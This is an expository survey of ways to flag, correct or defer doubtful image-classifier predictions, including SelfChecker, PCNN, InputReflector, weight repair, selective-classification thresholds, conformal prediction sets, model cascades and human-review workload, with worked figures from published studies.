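A network's early layers sometimes point to the right class even though its final layer gives the wrong one. Kaya and colleagues called this overthinking, and it is the idea behind SelfChecker, which Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2021) presented in *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*. SelfChecker flags doubtful labels and also proposes replacements:

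1. For every layer and class, it estimates how densely the training examples of that class fill each region of the layer's features. To do so, it places a small bell curve on each example and adds up the curves.
2. For a new input, each layer votes for the class with the highest density at that point.
3. If at least half of a selected group of layers disagree with the network's label, SelfChecker raises a provisional alarm.
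4. Other groups of layers then score every class, and the class with the highest score becomes the advice. If the advice is the same as the network's label, SelfChecker withdraws the alarm.

Even if the first vote supports the network's label, a similar second vote can raise an alarm. SelfChecker chooses a separate group of layers for each predicted class by trying every combination on labelled validation images. In step 4, it also gives more weight to classes that were often the true class when such alarms occurred in the validation set.

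Suppose the network labels a photograph of a fox "cat", but three of five selected layers vote for "fox", which is enough for a provisional alarm. In the second vote, "fox" gets three votes from the four layers selected for it and has a weight of 0.6, so its score is 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45. "Cat" gets two votes out of four and has a weight of 0.3, so its score is 0.15. SelfChecker therefore confirms the alarm and advises "fox".

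For a ResNet-20 network on CIFAR-100, the second vote reduced false alarms from 930 to 493, while the number of errors caught fell only from 2,571 to 2,468.

The advice was much less reliable than the alarms. With VGG16 on CIFAR-100, the alarms flagged 84% of the errors, but following the advice lowered accuracy from 66.79% to 66.16%. On CIFAR-10, the alarms flagged only 49% of VGG16's errors, but following the advice raised accuracy from 92.17% to 92.41%.

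### Counting corrected and broken labels

SelfChecker raises an alarm only if its advice differs from the network's label, so following the advice after a false alarm always replaces a correct label with a wrong one. Xiao and colleagues do not report how many errors the advice corrected, but the number can be calculated. VGG16 made 783 errors on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. SelfChecker flagged 386 of them, along with 107 correct labels. Following its advice produced a net gain of 24 correct labels, so the advice must have corrected 24 + 107 = 131 errors, or 34% of the 386 errors flagged.

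The table applies the same calculation to other networks. The last column shows the precision the alarms needed for the advice to break even, given the share of caught errors that the advice corrected.

| Dataset and network | Errors caught | False alarms | Errors corrected | Change in accuracy (points) | Alarm precision | Precision needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, VGG16 | 84 | 31 | 65 (77%) | +0.34 | 73% | 56% |
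| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-20 | 376 | 91 | 97 (26%) | +0.06 | 81% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 386 | 107 | 131 (34%) | +0.24 | 78% | 75% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 413 | 59 | 62 (15%) | +0.03 | 88% | 87% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 2,797 | 439 | 376 (13%) | −0.63 | 86% | 88% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 2,468 | 493 | 426 (17%) | −0.67 | 83% | 85% |

With VGG16, the alarms were more precise on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, but accuracy fell because the advice was right for only 13% of the caught errors. It still corrected 376 errors, compared with about 28 for random guessing among the other 99 classes. The hidden layers therefore contain information about the right class, but too little to make up for the false alarms. With ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the advice was right for 15% of the caught errors, barely more than the 11% expected from random guessing among the other nine classes.

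Xiao and colleagues give two reasons for the drop in accuracy on CIFAR-100. It has more classes, and its validation set has only 100 images per class, compared with 1,000 for CIFAR-10. They found that the advice raised accuracy when there were more than 200 validation images per class.

The shortage is severe because SelfChecker selects layers separately for each pair of predicted and true class. If VGG16 errs as often on validation images as on test images, CIFAR-100 provides about 3,300 errors for 9,900 pairs of different classes, or one error for every three pairs. CIFAR-10 provides about 780 errors for 90 pairs, or almost nine per pair. VGG16's 16 layers can form 65,535 different groups, and with so few errors, some groups will look good by chance. A user might avoid part of the loss by following the advice only for pairs of classes where it was reliable on additional labelled images.

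### An independent test of the alarms

Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, reran SelfChecker on the only network that SelfChecker's developers had supplied, a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10 with 80.45% accuracy. SelfChecker flagged 64.0% of the errors and 3.0% of the correct labels, compared with 61.9% and 2.0% in the original experiment. Pinconschi and colleagues consider this a successful replication with minor differences.

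Their comparison covers the alarms but not the advice. Still, the small difference in false alarms could turn a gain in accuracy into a loss. The original alarms caught about 1,210 errors and wrongly flagged 164 correct labels. The advice corrected about 182 of the errors, and accuracy rose by 0.18 percentage points. The replication caught 1,251 errors and wrongly flagged 239 correct labels. If the advice had been right equally often, it would have corrected about 188 errors, and accuracy would have fallen by 0.51 points.

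SelfChecker also used more than 40 GB of memory on this network, the most of the three tools compared. On tabular data, it crashed until Pinconschi and colleagues changed how it estimates densities.

### Comparing an image with examples of each likely class

The trust score compares an input with the nearest training example of each class, using a fixed measure of distance. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, train a second network to make this comparison. Their method takes the ten classes with the highest softmax probabilities and finds the nearest training image in each. The second network, called the comparator, receives the input together with one of these images and estimates the probability that both show the same class. The score of a class is then

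network's probability × comparator's probability

and the class with the highest score becomes the label.

Suppose the network gives a photograph probabilities of 0.40 for cat, 0.35 for fox and 0.25 for dog, and the comparator returns 0.30, 0.90 and 0.20. Multiplying each pair gives scores of 0.12, 0.32 and 0.05, so the label changes to fox. If the network had given cat 0.90 and fox 0.06, their scores would be 0.27 and 0.05, and the label would stay cat. Multiplying makes confident labels harder to change without needing a separate threshold.

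The comparator learns from pairs of training images. Some pairs show the same class, and the others combine an image with its closest lookalike from another class that the network rated as probable. With these difficult pairs, Nguyen and colleagues reached 88.59% accuracy on photographs of 200 bird species, compared with 86.55% when they took the second image from a random class.

The method was tested on birds, cars and dogs. One of the bird networks was pretrained on iNaturalist, a large collection of wildlife photographs, and the other networks were pretrained on ImageNet. The third column of the table ranks the ten classes by the comparator's output alone.

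| Images and network | Network alone | Comparator alone | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNet-50 (iNaturalist) | 85.83% | 87.72% | 88.59% |
| Birds, ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 62.98% | 71.63% | 74.46% |
| Cars, ResNet-50 | 89.73% | 89.90% | 91.06% |
| Dogs, ResNet-50 | 85.82% | 83.39% | 86.31% |
| Dogs, ResNet-18 | 78.75% | 75.34% | 79.58% |

The product was more accurate than the network alone in all ten combinations of network and dataset that Nguyen and colleagues tested. The better bird network had a net gain of 160 correct labels on 5,794 test images, but the ResNet-50 on dogs gained only 42 on 8,580. There, using the comparator alone reduced the number of correct labels by about 208, so its scores helped only when combined with the network's probabilities.

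An untrained comparison worked much worse. Nguyen and colleagues ranked the ten classes by how similar the network's features for the input were to those for the nearest example in each class, and accuracy on birds fell from 85.83% to 60.20%. This method is close to switching every label to the nearest class. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the features do not separate similar species well enough. However, a vote among the 20 nearest training images, using the same kind of features and the same similarity measure, reached 85.46%, so much of the loss may come from relying on a single example per class.

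A comparator can also correct a classifier that was not used to train it. Nguyen and colleagues combined the comparator built from the iNaturalist network with three weaker ResNets, and accuracy rose by around 20 points. Much of this gain probably comes from the comparator's use of features from a network trained on many more wildlife photographs. That network was 85.83% accurate by itself, so a user who has it could use it instead of the weaker ones.

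The extra comparisons make classification 7.3 times slower, increasing the time for 1,000 images from 8.8 to 64.6 seconds. A failure flag could reduce this time. If a user ran the comparator only on the 20% of images with the lowest MCP, 1,000 images would take about 20 seconds. This should lose little accuracy, because the comparator seldom changes a label assigned with very high confidence.

### Knowing how the images are distorted

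Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Generalizing Neural Networks by Reflecting Deviating Data in Production*, describe InputReflector, a system for images that show familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions, such as blur or bright light. It adds two helper networks to the classifier. The first measures how far an input is from the nearest training image, in a feature space where more distortion means a greater distance. Two thresholds then determine what happens:

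- below the lower threshold, InputReflector keeps the classifier's label
- above the upper threshold, it rejects the input as out of distribution
- between the two, the second helper network finds the most similar training image, and InputReflector returns the label of that image

InputReflector recognised 77.19% of the distorted images and fixed 77.50% of them. These results are much better than SelfChecker's, but the test was also more favourable in two ways. First, the helper networks had trained on blurred copies of the training images, and blur was one of the four distortions in the test, along with changes in brightness, contrast and zoom. Second, Xiao and colleagues adjusted the distortion of each test image until the classifier began to get it wrong. Nearly all the predicted labels for distorted images were therefore already wrong, so replacing them could break very few correct ones.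 The main risk was that InputReflector would mistake an ordinary image for a distorted one.

An alternative is to retrain the classifier itself on the blurred images. The table compares the two approaches on mixtures of ordinary and distorted images, with results averaged over three datasets and three networks.

| Distortion in the test | Classifier alone | SelfChecker's advice | Classifier retrained with blurred images | InputReflector |
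|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 50.8% | 53.0% | 91.6% | 90.8% |
| Brightness | 49.5% | 54.0% | 79.3% | 81.4% |

Across all four distortions, retraining reached 84.02% and InputReflector 84.63%, a difference that Xiao and colleagues do not consider significant. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the blurred training images, whether the classifier or a helper network learns from them. SelfChecker had no distorted images to learn from and improved accuracy by only a few points.

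InputReflector still has some advantages over retraining. It leaves the classifier unchanged and can reject inputs that belong to no known class. It also performed better when the extra training images included adversarial ones, which lowered the retrained classifier's accuracy on ordinary images.

### Replacing the flagged image

Another way to correct a label is to keep the classifier and change its input. Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues do this in *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks for Anomalies and Adversaries in Deployment*, which extends SelfChecker to adversarial inputs. The new version, SelfChecker++, uses the same alarms but produces its advice with a generator, a network trained to turn random numbers into images like those in the training set. After an alarm, SelfChecker++ searches for the numbers that generate the image closest to the flagged one, then classifies the generated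 image. Because the generator has learned only what ordinary images look like, this image should lack the attacker's changes.

The table shows accuracy on a mixture of ordinary test images and images altered by PGD, an attack that changes an image in many small steps. The last column shows accuracy when the classifier receives a generated match for every image, flagged or not.

| Dataset | Classifier alone | SelfChecker | SelfChecker++ | All images replaced |
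|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 53.05% | 54.05% | 89.20% | 68.88% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 45.75% | 45.73% | 69.43% | 65.63% |
| CIFAR-10 | 47.73% | 48.38% | 58.33% | 28.75% |

The CIFAR-10 results show how a flag can make a poor correction method useful. Replacing every image with its generated match lowered accuracy by 19 points, but replacing only the flagged images raised it by almost 11. Out of every 1,000 images in the mixture, the classifier mislabelled about 523. SelfChecker++ flagged 400 of these and only 17 correctly labelled images, a precision of 96%. Its replacements produced a net gain of 106 correct labels, so it must have corrected between 106 and 123 of the 400 flagged errors. The exact number depends on how many of the 17 correct labels became wrong, and some may have stayed correct because the classifier can give a generated match the same label as the original.

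SelfChecker++ corrected 27% to 31% of the errors it caught, a smaller share than SelfChecker achieved with VGG16 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The gain in accuracy was still over 40 times as large because more than half the labels in the mixture were wrong, which left many more errors to correct and far fewer correct labels to change by mistake. An attacker who knew about the alarms and the generator might find changes that get past both.

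### Changing the network's weights

A flag can help find failures, but someone must label them before a developer can use them to repair the network itself. Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, introduce Arachne, which needs a few misclassified images with their correct labels and 200 images that the network already classifies correctly. It selects weights in the last layer that strongly affect both the error and the output, then searches for new values that fix the failures and preserve the correct predictions.

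A change to the weights affects every later input, unlike a correction to one flagged label. Sohn and colleagues measured the side effects on networks they had deliberately undertrained. They gave Arachne five examples of each network's most common error, which was labelling shirts "T-shirt" on Fashion-MNIST and cats "dog" on CIFAR-10. For comparison, they also retrained the networks on the same images. The table shows the average effect on the 10,000 test images over 30 attempts.

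| Dataset | Method | Wrong labels fixed | Right labels broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Arachne | 67 | 89 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Retraining | 141 | 122 |
| CIFAR-10 | Arachne | 106 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10 | Retraining | 549 | 452 |

On CIFAR-10, Arachne corrected about 90 predictions for cat images but broke 51 for dog images. It mostly moved the boundary between the two classes. Sohn and colleagues describe it as a way to trade some errors for others until proper retraining is possible, not to raise overall accuracy. Retraining gave a larger net gain but changed many more predictions, including those for classes unrelated to the error.

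The side effects can also accumulate. In another experiment, Sohn and colleagues fully trained a CIFAR-10 network and tried to repair 20 misclassified images one after another. Arachne succeeded with 15, but accuracy on 5,000 other images fell from 72.3% to 70.0%, a net loss of about 115 correct labels. The effect of a single repair ranged from a gain of 0.28 percentage points to a loss of 0.64. The 200 images meant to protect existing behaviour all stayed correctly classified after each successful repair. These came from the training set, which the network had fitted perfectly, so they were probably too easy to reveal the damage.

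*NNrepair* (Usman, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) replaces the random search with a constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a list of conditions. The conditions require the selected failures to become correct and the selected correct labels to stay correct. NNrepair can change the last layer or an earlier one. For an earlier layer, it requires the failing images to switch on the same neurons as correctly classified images of their class. It computes a separate repair for each class and combines them.

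Usman and colleagues tried several ways of combining the repairs and reported the one that did best on the test images, so the results in the table are somewhat optimistic. An attacker had tampered with the poisoned networks' training data. A small white square in the corner of an image made the MNIST network predict "7" and the CIFAR-10 network predict "horse".

| Network and problem | Accuracy on problem images | After repair | Change on ordinary images (points) |
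|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, poisoned | 10.38% | 55.94% | −3.11 |
| MNIST, adversarial | 28.37% | 38.77% | −3.14 |
| CIFAR-10, poisoned | 15.89% | 19.66% | −0.61 |

On adversarial CIFAR-10 images, the best repair raised accuracy by only 0.34 points and lowered it by 0.07 points on ordinary ones.

When there was no attack and the aim was just to reduce errors, NNrepair raised accuracy by only 0.20 points on one MNIST network, 0.02 on a better one and 0.16 on CIFAR-10. The large gain on poisoned MNIST images was possible because all those failures had the same cause, and the repair could use labelled examples of it.

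Such a repair raises overall accuracy only if the problem images are common enough. The poisoned MNIST network gains 45.56 points on poisoned images and loses 3.11 points on ordinary ones, so more than 6.4% of inputs must be poisoned for the repair to help. For the adversarial MNIST images, the share must exceed 23%. A reliable flag for the problem images would remove this trade-off, because the user could run the repaired network on flagged images and the original network on all others.

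## What should be done with a flagged input that cannot be corrected?

If no better label is available, the user can withhold the label, return several candidates, or pass the input to a larger model or a person. These options differ in the source of the information the network lacks.

| Response | Source of the missing information | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the label | None | The input stays unlabelled |
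| Return candidate labels | Whoever picks one of them | Someone still has to decide |
| Ask a larger model | That model's capacity and training | More computing per flagged input |
| Ask a person | The person's knowledge, and perhaps other evidence such as a patient's history | Working time |

### Setting a threshold for a target error rate

A user who wants at most 5% of the accepted labels to be wrong can take labelled images that the network did not train on and lower the threshold until 5% of the accepted labels are wrong. The error rate on new images will often be higher than 5%, because this method tends to select thresholds that had low error rates on the labelled images by chance. Zhou and Wang tested it on artificial data with 200 labelled examples in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026). On new data, the error rate exceeded the 5% target in 49% to 73%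 of trials, depending on how common errors were.

A safer method uses an upper limit on the error rate that allows for chance. If the true error rate were 5%, the probability that m accepted labels are all correct would be 0.95^m, which falls below 5% at m = 59. A user who tests a single threshold and finds that all 59 accepted labels are correct can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. If some labels are wrong, a similar calculation gives a higher limit.

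Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so each test has to be stricter. *ShiftGuard* divides the 5% risk of a false conclusion among 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size. This raises the minimum number of labeled examples needed, even when the classifier makes no errors on them, from 59 to 171. The table shows its results for MCP on CIFAR-10 with a 5% target.

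| Labelled images | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Upper limit | Coverage on test images | Error rate on test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 178 | 0 | 4.80% | 70.8% | 0.65% |
| 500 | 401 | 4 | 4.22% | 80.4% | 1.28% |
| 1,000 | 845 | 15 | 4.04% | 84.8% | 2.06% |

More labelled images let the user accept more predictions. The error rates on the test images are far below 5%, so the method rejects more predictions than necessary. Much of this excess rejection comes from the 315 tests. With a single threshold chosen in advance, 15 errors among 845 labels would give an upper limit on the error rate of about 2.7% instead of 4.04%.

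Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, reduce the number of tests with a binary search. Their algorithm sorts the labelled examples by score and tests a threshold in the middle. If the upper limit is below the target, it tries a looser threshold, and otherwise a stricter one. With 5,000 examples this takes only 13 steps. When the search finds a threshold that meets the target r, the guarantee is

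P(selective risk > r) < δ

where δ is the risk of failure that the user permits, and the probability refers to the random draw of the labelled examples. The guarantee holds for any score, including the trust score. A score that ranks predictions badly reduces coverage, sometimes until no threshold meets the target.

Using maximum class probability, with δ set to 0.1% and a target error rate of 5%, Geifman and El-Yaniv could accept 96% of a network's labels on CIFAR-10, 45% on CIFAR-100 and 49% on ImageNet. With a 2% target, they could accept 85%, 21% and 26%. The error rate on separate test images stayed below the target each time.

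*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes a way to avoid dividing δ. The user starts with a strict threshold and loosens it step by step until the upper limit first exceeds the target. The search can end at a bad threshold only if it accepts the first bad one it meets, and the chance of that is at most δ.

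### Returning several labels

Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to decide how many candidates to return. The basic method has three steps:

1. Take n labelled images that the network did not train on. Give each a score of 1 − p, where p is the network's probability for the true class.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and find the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the permitted error rate. Call this score q.
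3. For a new image, return every class with a probability of at least 1 − q.

With 500 images and an α of 10%, q is the 451st score. If q is 0.80, the method returns every class with a probability of at least 0.20. A photograph with probabilities of 0.66 for cat, 0.24 for fox and 0.10 for dog gets the set "cat or fox". A photograph with 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 for the same classes gets all three labels.

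The guarantee, which Angelopoulos and Bates state for any network, however inaccurate, is

1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the true class) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

It holds because the new image's score is equally likely to take any of the 501 positions in the ranking. The chance that it takes one of the first 451 is 451/501, or just over 90%.

Because this 90% is only an average, the rate for flagged inputs can be much lower. For example, if the sets contain the true class 95% of the time for the easiest 90% of inputs and only 45% of the time for the other 10%, the average is still 90%. A user who needs candidates only for flagged inputs should choose q using only flagged images with known labels. The guarantee then applies to flagged inputs, though the sets are usually larger.

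Someone still has to choose a label from the conformal set. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial with 450 paid participants, who identified objects in briefly shown photographs, emotions in online comments or types of names in sentences. They received either no help, the network's top three labels or a conformal set. Participants given conformal sets were the most accurate on all three tasks, but they were not consistently faster.

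The benefit for flagged inputs is less certain. Conformal sets helped most when they contained a single label, which happens when the network is confident. The network alone beat the assisted participants on two of the three tasks. On the online comments, it was right 67.2% of the time, compared with 59.1% for people with conformal sets. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) adds that it is not well defined how a person should best use such a set. For example, a doctor who suspects a disease outside the set has no rule for weighing that suspicion against the 90% guarantee.

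### When new inputs differ from the labelled ones

Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee and the conformal guarantee both assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out labelled examples. *ShiftGuard* used only clean CIFAR-10 photographs, so it did not test what happens when this assumption fails, and it claims no protection against changes in the data.

Zhou and Wang ran such a test on artificial data in six groups that differed in their error rates and in how well the score worked. They set thresholds with an exact upper limit and allowed a 10% risk of failure. The error rate exceeded the target in at most 1% of trials when the labelled examples came from all six groups, but in 11% to 30% of trials when they came from three groups and the new inputs came from the other three.

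The failures came from groups that were harder than the labelled data suggested. In another experiment, the task was to recognise AI-generated images from seven generators, three of which were missing from the labelled data. With a 20% target, the error rate never exceeded the target if at most one of the three hardest generators was missing. It exceeded the target in 21% of runs with two of them missing and in every run with all three missing, although only one of the 35 possible selections leaves out all three. Setting a threshold for each labelled group and using the strictest one mostly prevented failures on the artificial data, but at a 10% target it cut coverage from 62% to 2%.

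If only the mix of inputs changes and the user knows how it has changed, weighting the labelled examples can restore the conformal guarantee. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a system calibrated on scans of equal numbers of infants and adults, when only 5% of its future patients are infants. Each infant's scan should then get a weight of 0.05/0.50 = 0.1 and each adult's 0.95/0.50 = 1.9.

*Available Guardrails* (2026) shows that such a correction can restore precision but leave coverage low. When requests outside the known classes rose to 30% of the total, precision at the old threshold (the share of accepted answers that were right) fell to 75%. Reweighting with the exact new frequencies raised precision to 94%, but coverage was only 46%.

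Reweighting cannot help if the inputs look the same but their correct labels have changed. In the same experiments, collecting new labels after a 5% change of this kind restored precision to 91% but roughly halved coverage. After a 10% change, the recalibrated system rejected every input. Monitoring was also slow. With 2,000 checks, it detected a 2.5% change only 11.3% of the time.

Changing the threshold cannot restore the flag's ranking of inputs. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) found that as images became more corrupted, selective classifiers fell further short of a perfect ranking. A user then has to reject more inputs to reach the same error rate, and there may be no threshold that reaches it.

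### Asking a larger model

In a cascade, a small model labels every input and passes those with a low MCP to a larger model. If the larger model needs ten times as much computation per input and receives 20% of the inputs, the cascade uses on average 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 times as much computation as the small model alone.

The larger model is useful only where it does better. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, prove that the best rule is to pass on an input if

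P(large model is right) − P(small model is right) > c

where c is the cost of using the large model, expressed as a share of the cost of an error. Chow's cost rule is the special case in which the second decision is always right. MCP estimates only the small model's chance of being right, so it cannot tell whether the large model would do any better.

Suppose c is 0.10 and three images have the following chances of a right label.

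| Image | Small model | Large model | Gain | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox in an unusual pose | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | Pass on |
| Cat in poor light | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.15 | Pass on |
| Unrecognisable blur | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | Keep |

An accurate MCP would be lowest for the blurred image, so the system would send that image to the large model first, even though the large model can only guess too. MCP is sufficient when the large model improves most on the inputs where the small model is least reliable, for example when the large model is equally reliable on every input. On standard ImageNet images, with both models trained on all classes, MCP was highly competitive with more elaborate rules.

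Jitkrittum and colleagues created inputs on which both models fail by giving random labels to the training images of 10 or 25 CIFAR-100 classes. MCP sent many images from these classes to the larger model, which did no better on them. MCP also did poorly when the larger model had trained on every dog photograph in ImageNet but only 2% or 4% of the other images, and many of the low-confidence images it sent to that model showed something other than a dog.

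A small additional network can learn from labelled examples to predict when the larger model is likely to do better than the small one. It needs only the small model's probabilities, so the larger model does not have to run first. It beat MCP in both difficult situations, but overfitted its training data in another test. Sending an input to a human reviewer likewise makes sense only when the reviewer is likely to do better. If nobody could recognise the animal in a blurred photograph, the user should take another or leave the image unlabelled.

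### The load on human reviewers

Suppose a classifier labels 100,000 images a day and 5% of its labels are wrong. A flag catches 60% of the errors and marks 5% of the correct labels. Reviewers then receive 3,000 wrong labels and 4,750 correct ones, and the flag misses the other 2,000 errors. At one minute per image, the 7,750 reviews take 129 hours, or a full working day for about 16 people.

These rates are realistic: when *ShiftGuard* rejected a tenth of its test images by MCP, they were 60% and 6%.

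The table shows how the load changes if the classifier's error rate changes but the flag's two rates stay the same.

| Classifier's error rate | Wrong labels reviewed | Correct labels reviewed | Share of reviews that find an error | Errors passed unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6,000 | 4,500 | 57% | 4,000 |
| 5% | 3,000 | 4,750 | 39% | 2,000 |
| 1% | 600 | 4,950 | 11% | 400 |

Reducing the error rate from 10% to 1% only about halves the number of reviews, because most of the remaining reviews are false alarms. Reviewers who find an error in only one in nine images may also become less attentive.

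Reviewers also make mistakes. When the network's error rate is 5%, its labels are right for 4,750 of the 7,750 flagged images, or 61%. Reviewers who are right 95% of the time on these images would raise overall accuracy from 95% to 97.6%. If they were right less than 61% of the time, replacing the network's labels with theirs would lower accuracy.

### How well people decide flagged cases

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) measured how a flag affects medical decisions. In an online survey based on real cases, they asked 259 clinicians how they would treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or any combination of these, and each condition has its own treatment.

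Every clinician decided three cases without AI and then six with it. A random half of the clinicians saw all the AI's predictions. The other half saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of each flagged prediction. The researchers used the true diagnoses to create the flag, which caught every wrong prediction. Only about 11% of the predictions it withheld were right, so it was far better than MCP or the trust score would be.

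The table shows the clinicians' decisions about the conditions for which the AI's prediction was flagged.

| | No AI | Flagged predictions shown | Flagged predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the flagged predictions prevented the increase in unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than without AI. The increase in missed treatments was statistically significant, while the fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. For these patients, a missed treatment may do more harm than an unneeded one.

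The results of Jabbour and colleagues contradict the usual assumption in simulations of human review that people decide flagged cases as if no AI were involved. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, although they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. The predictions still displayed may also have drawn their attention to the other conditions.

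Experience with decision-support tools may reduce the problem. The rate of missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool, but by only 2 points among those who had. The experienced group also included a larger share of physicians, so experience may not be the cause. Decisions in an online survey may also differ from those in a hospital, where mistakes have consequences. A hospital that plans to use a flag should therefore measure its staff's accuracy on flagged cases instead of assuming it equals their usual accuracy.

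### What the flags cost to run

MCP adds almost no computing time. In *ShiftGuard*, classifying an image took 0.268 milliseconds on a graphics processor, and even the score combining three signals added only 0.008 milliseconds.

The trust score takes more computation because of its neighbour search. Searching for the neighbours of 100,000 images would take a graphics processor a little over two minutes at the speed Xiong and colleagues measured for CIFAR-10. With 1,000 classes instead of ten, it could take about four hours unless the searches run in parallel.

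Both are small compared with 129 hours of human review. Lowering the false alarm rate from 5% to 4% would save 950 reviews a day, or about 16 hours of work. A trust score that achieved this without missing more errors would easily be worth the computation, but on most deep image classifiers, trust scores rank errors less well than MCP.
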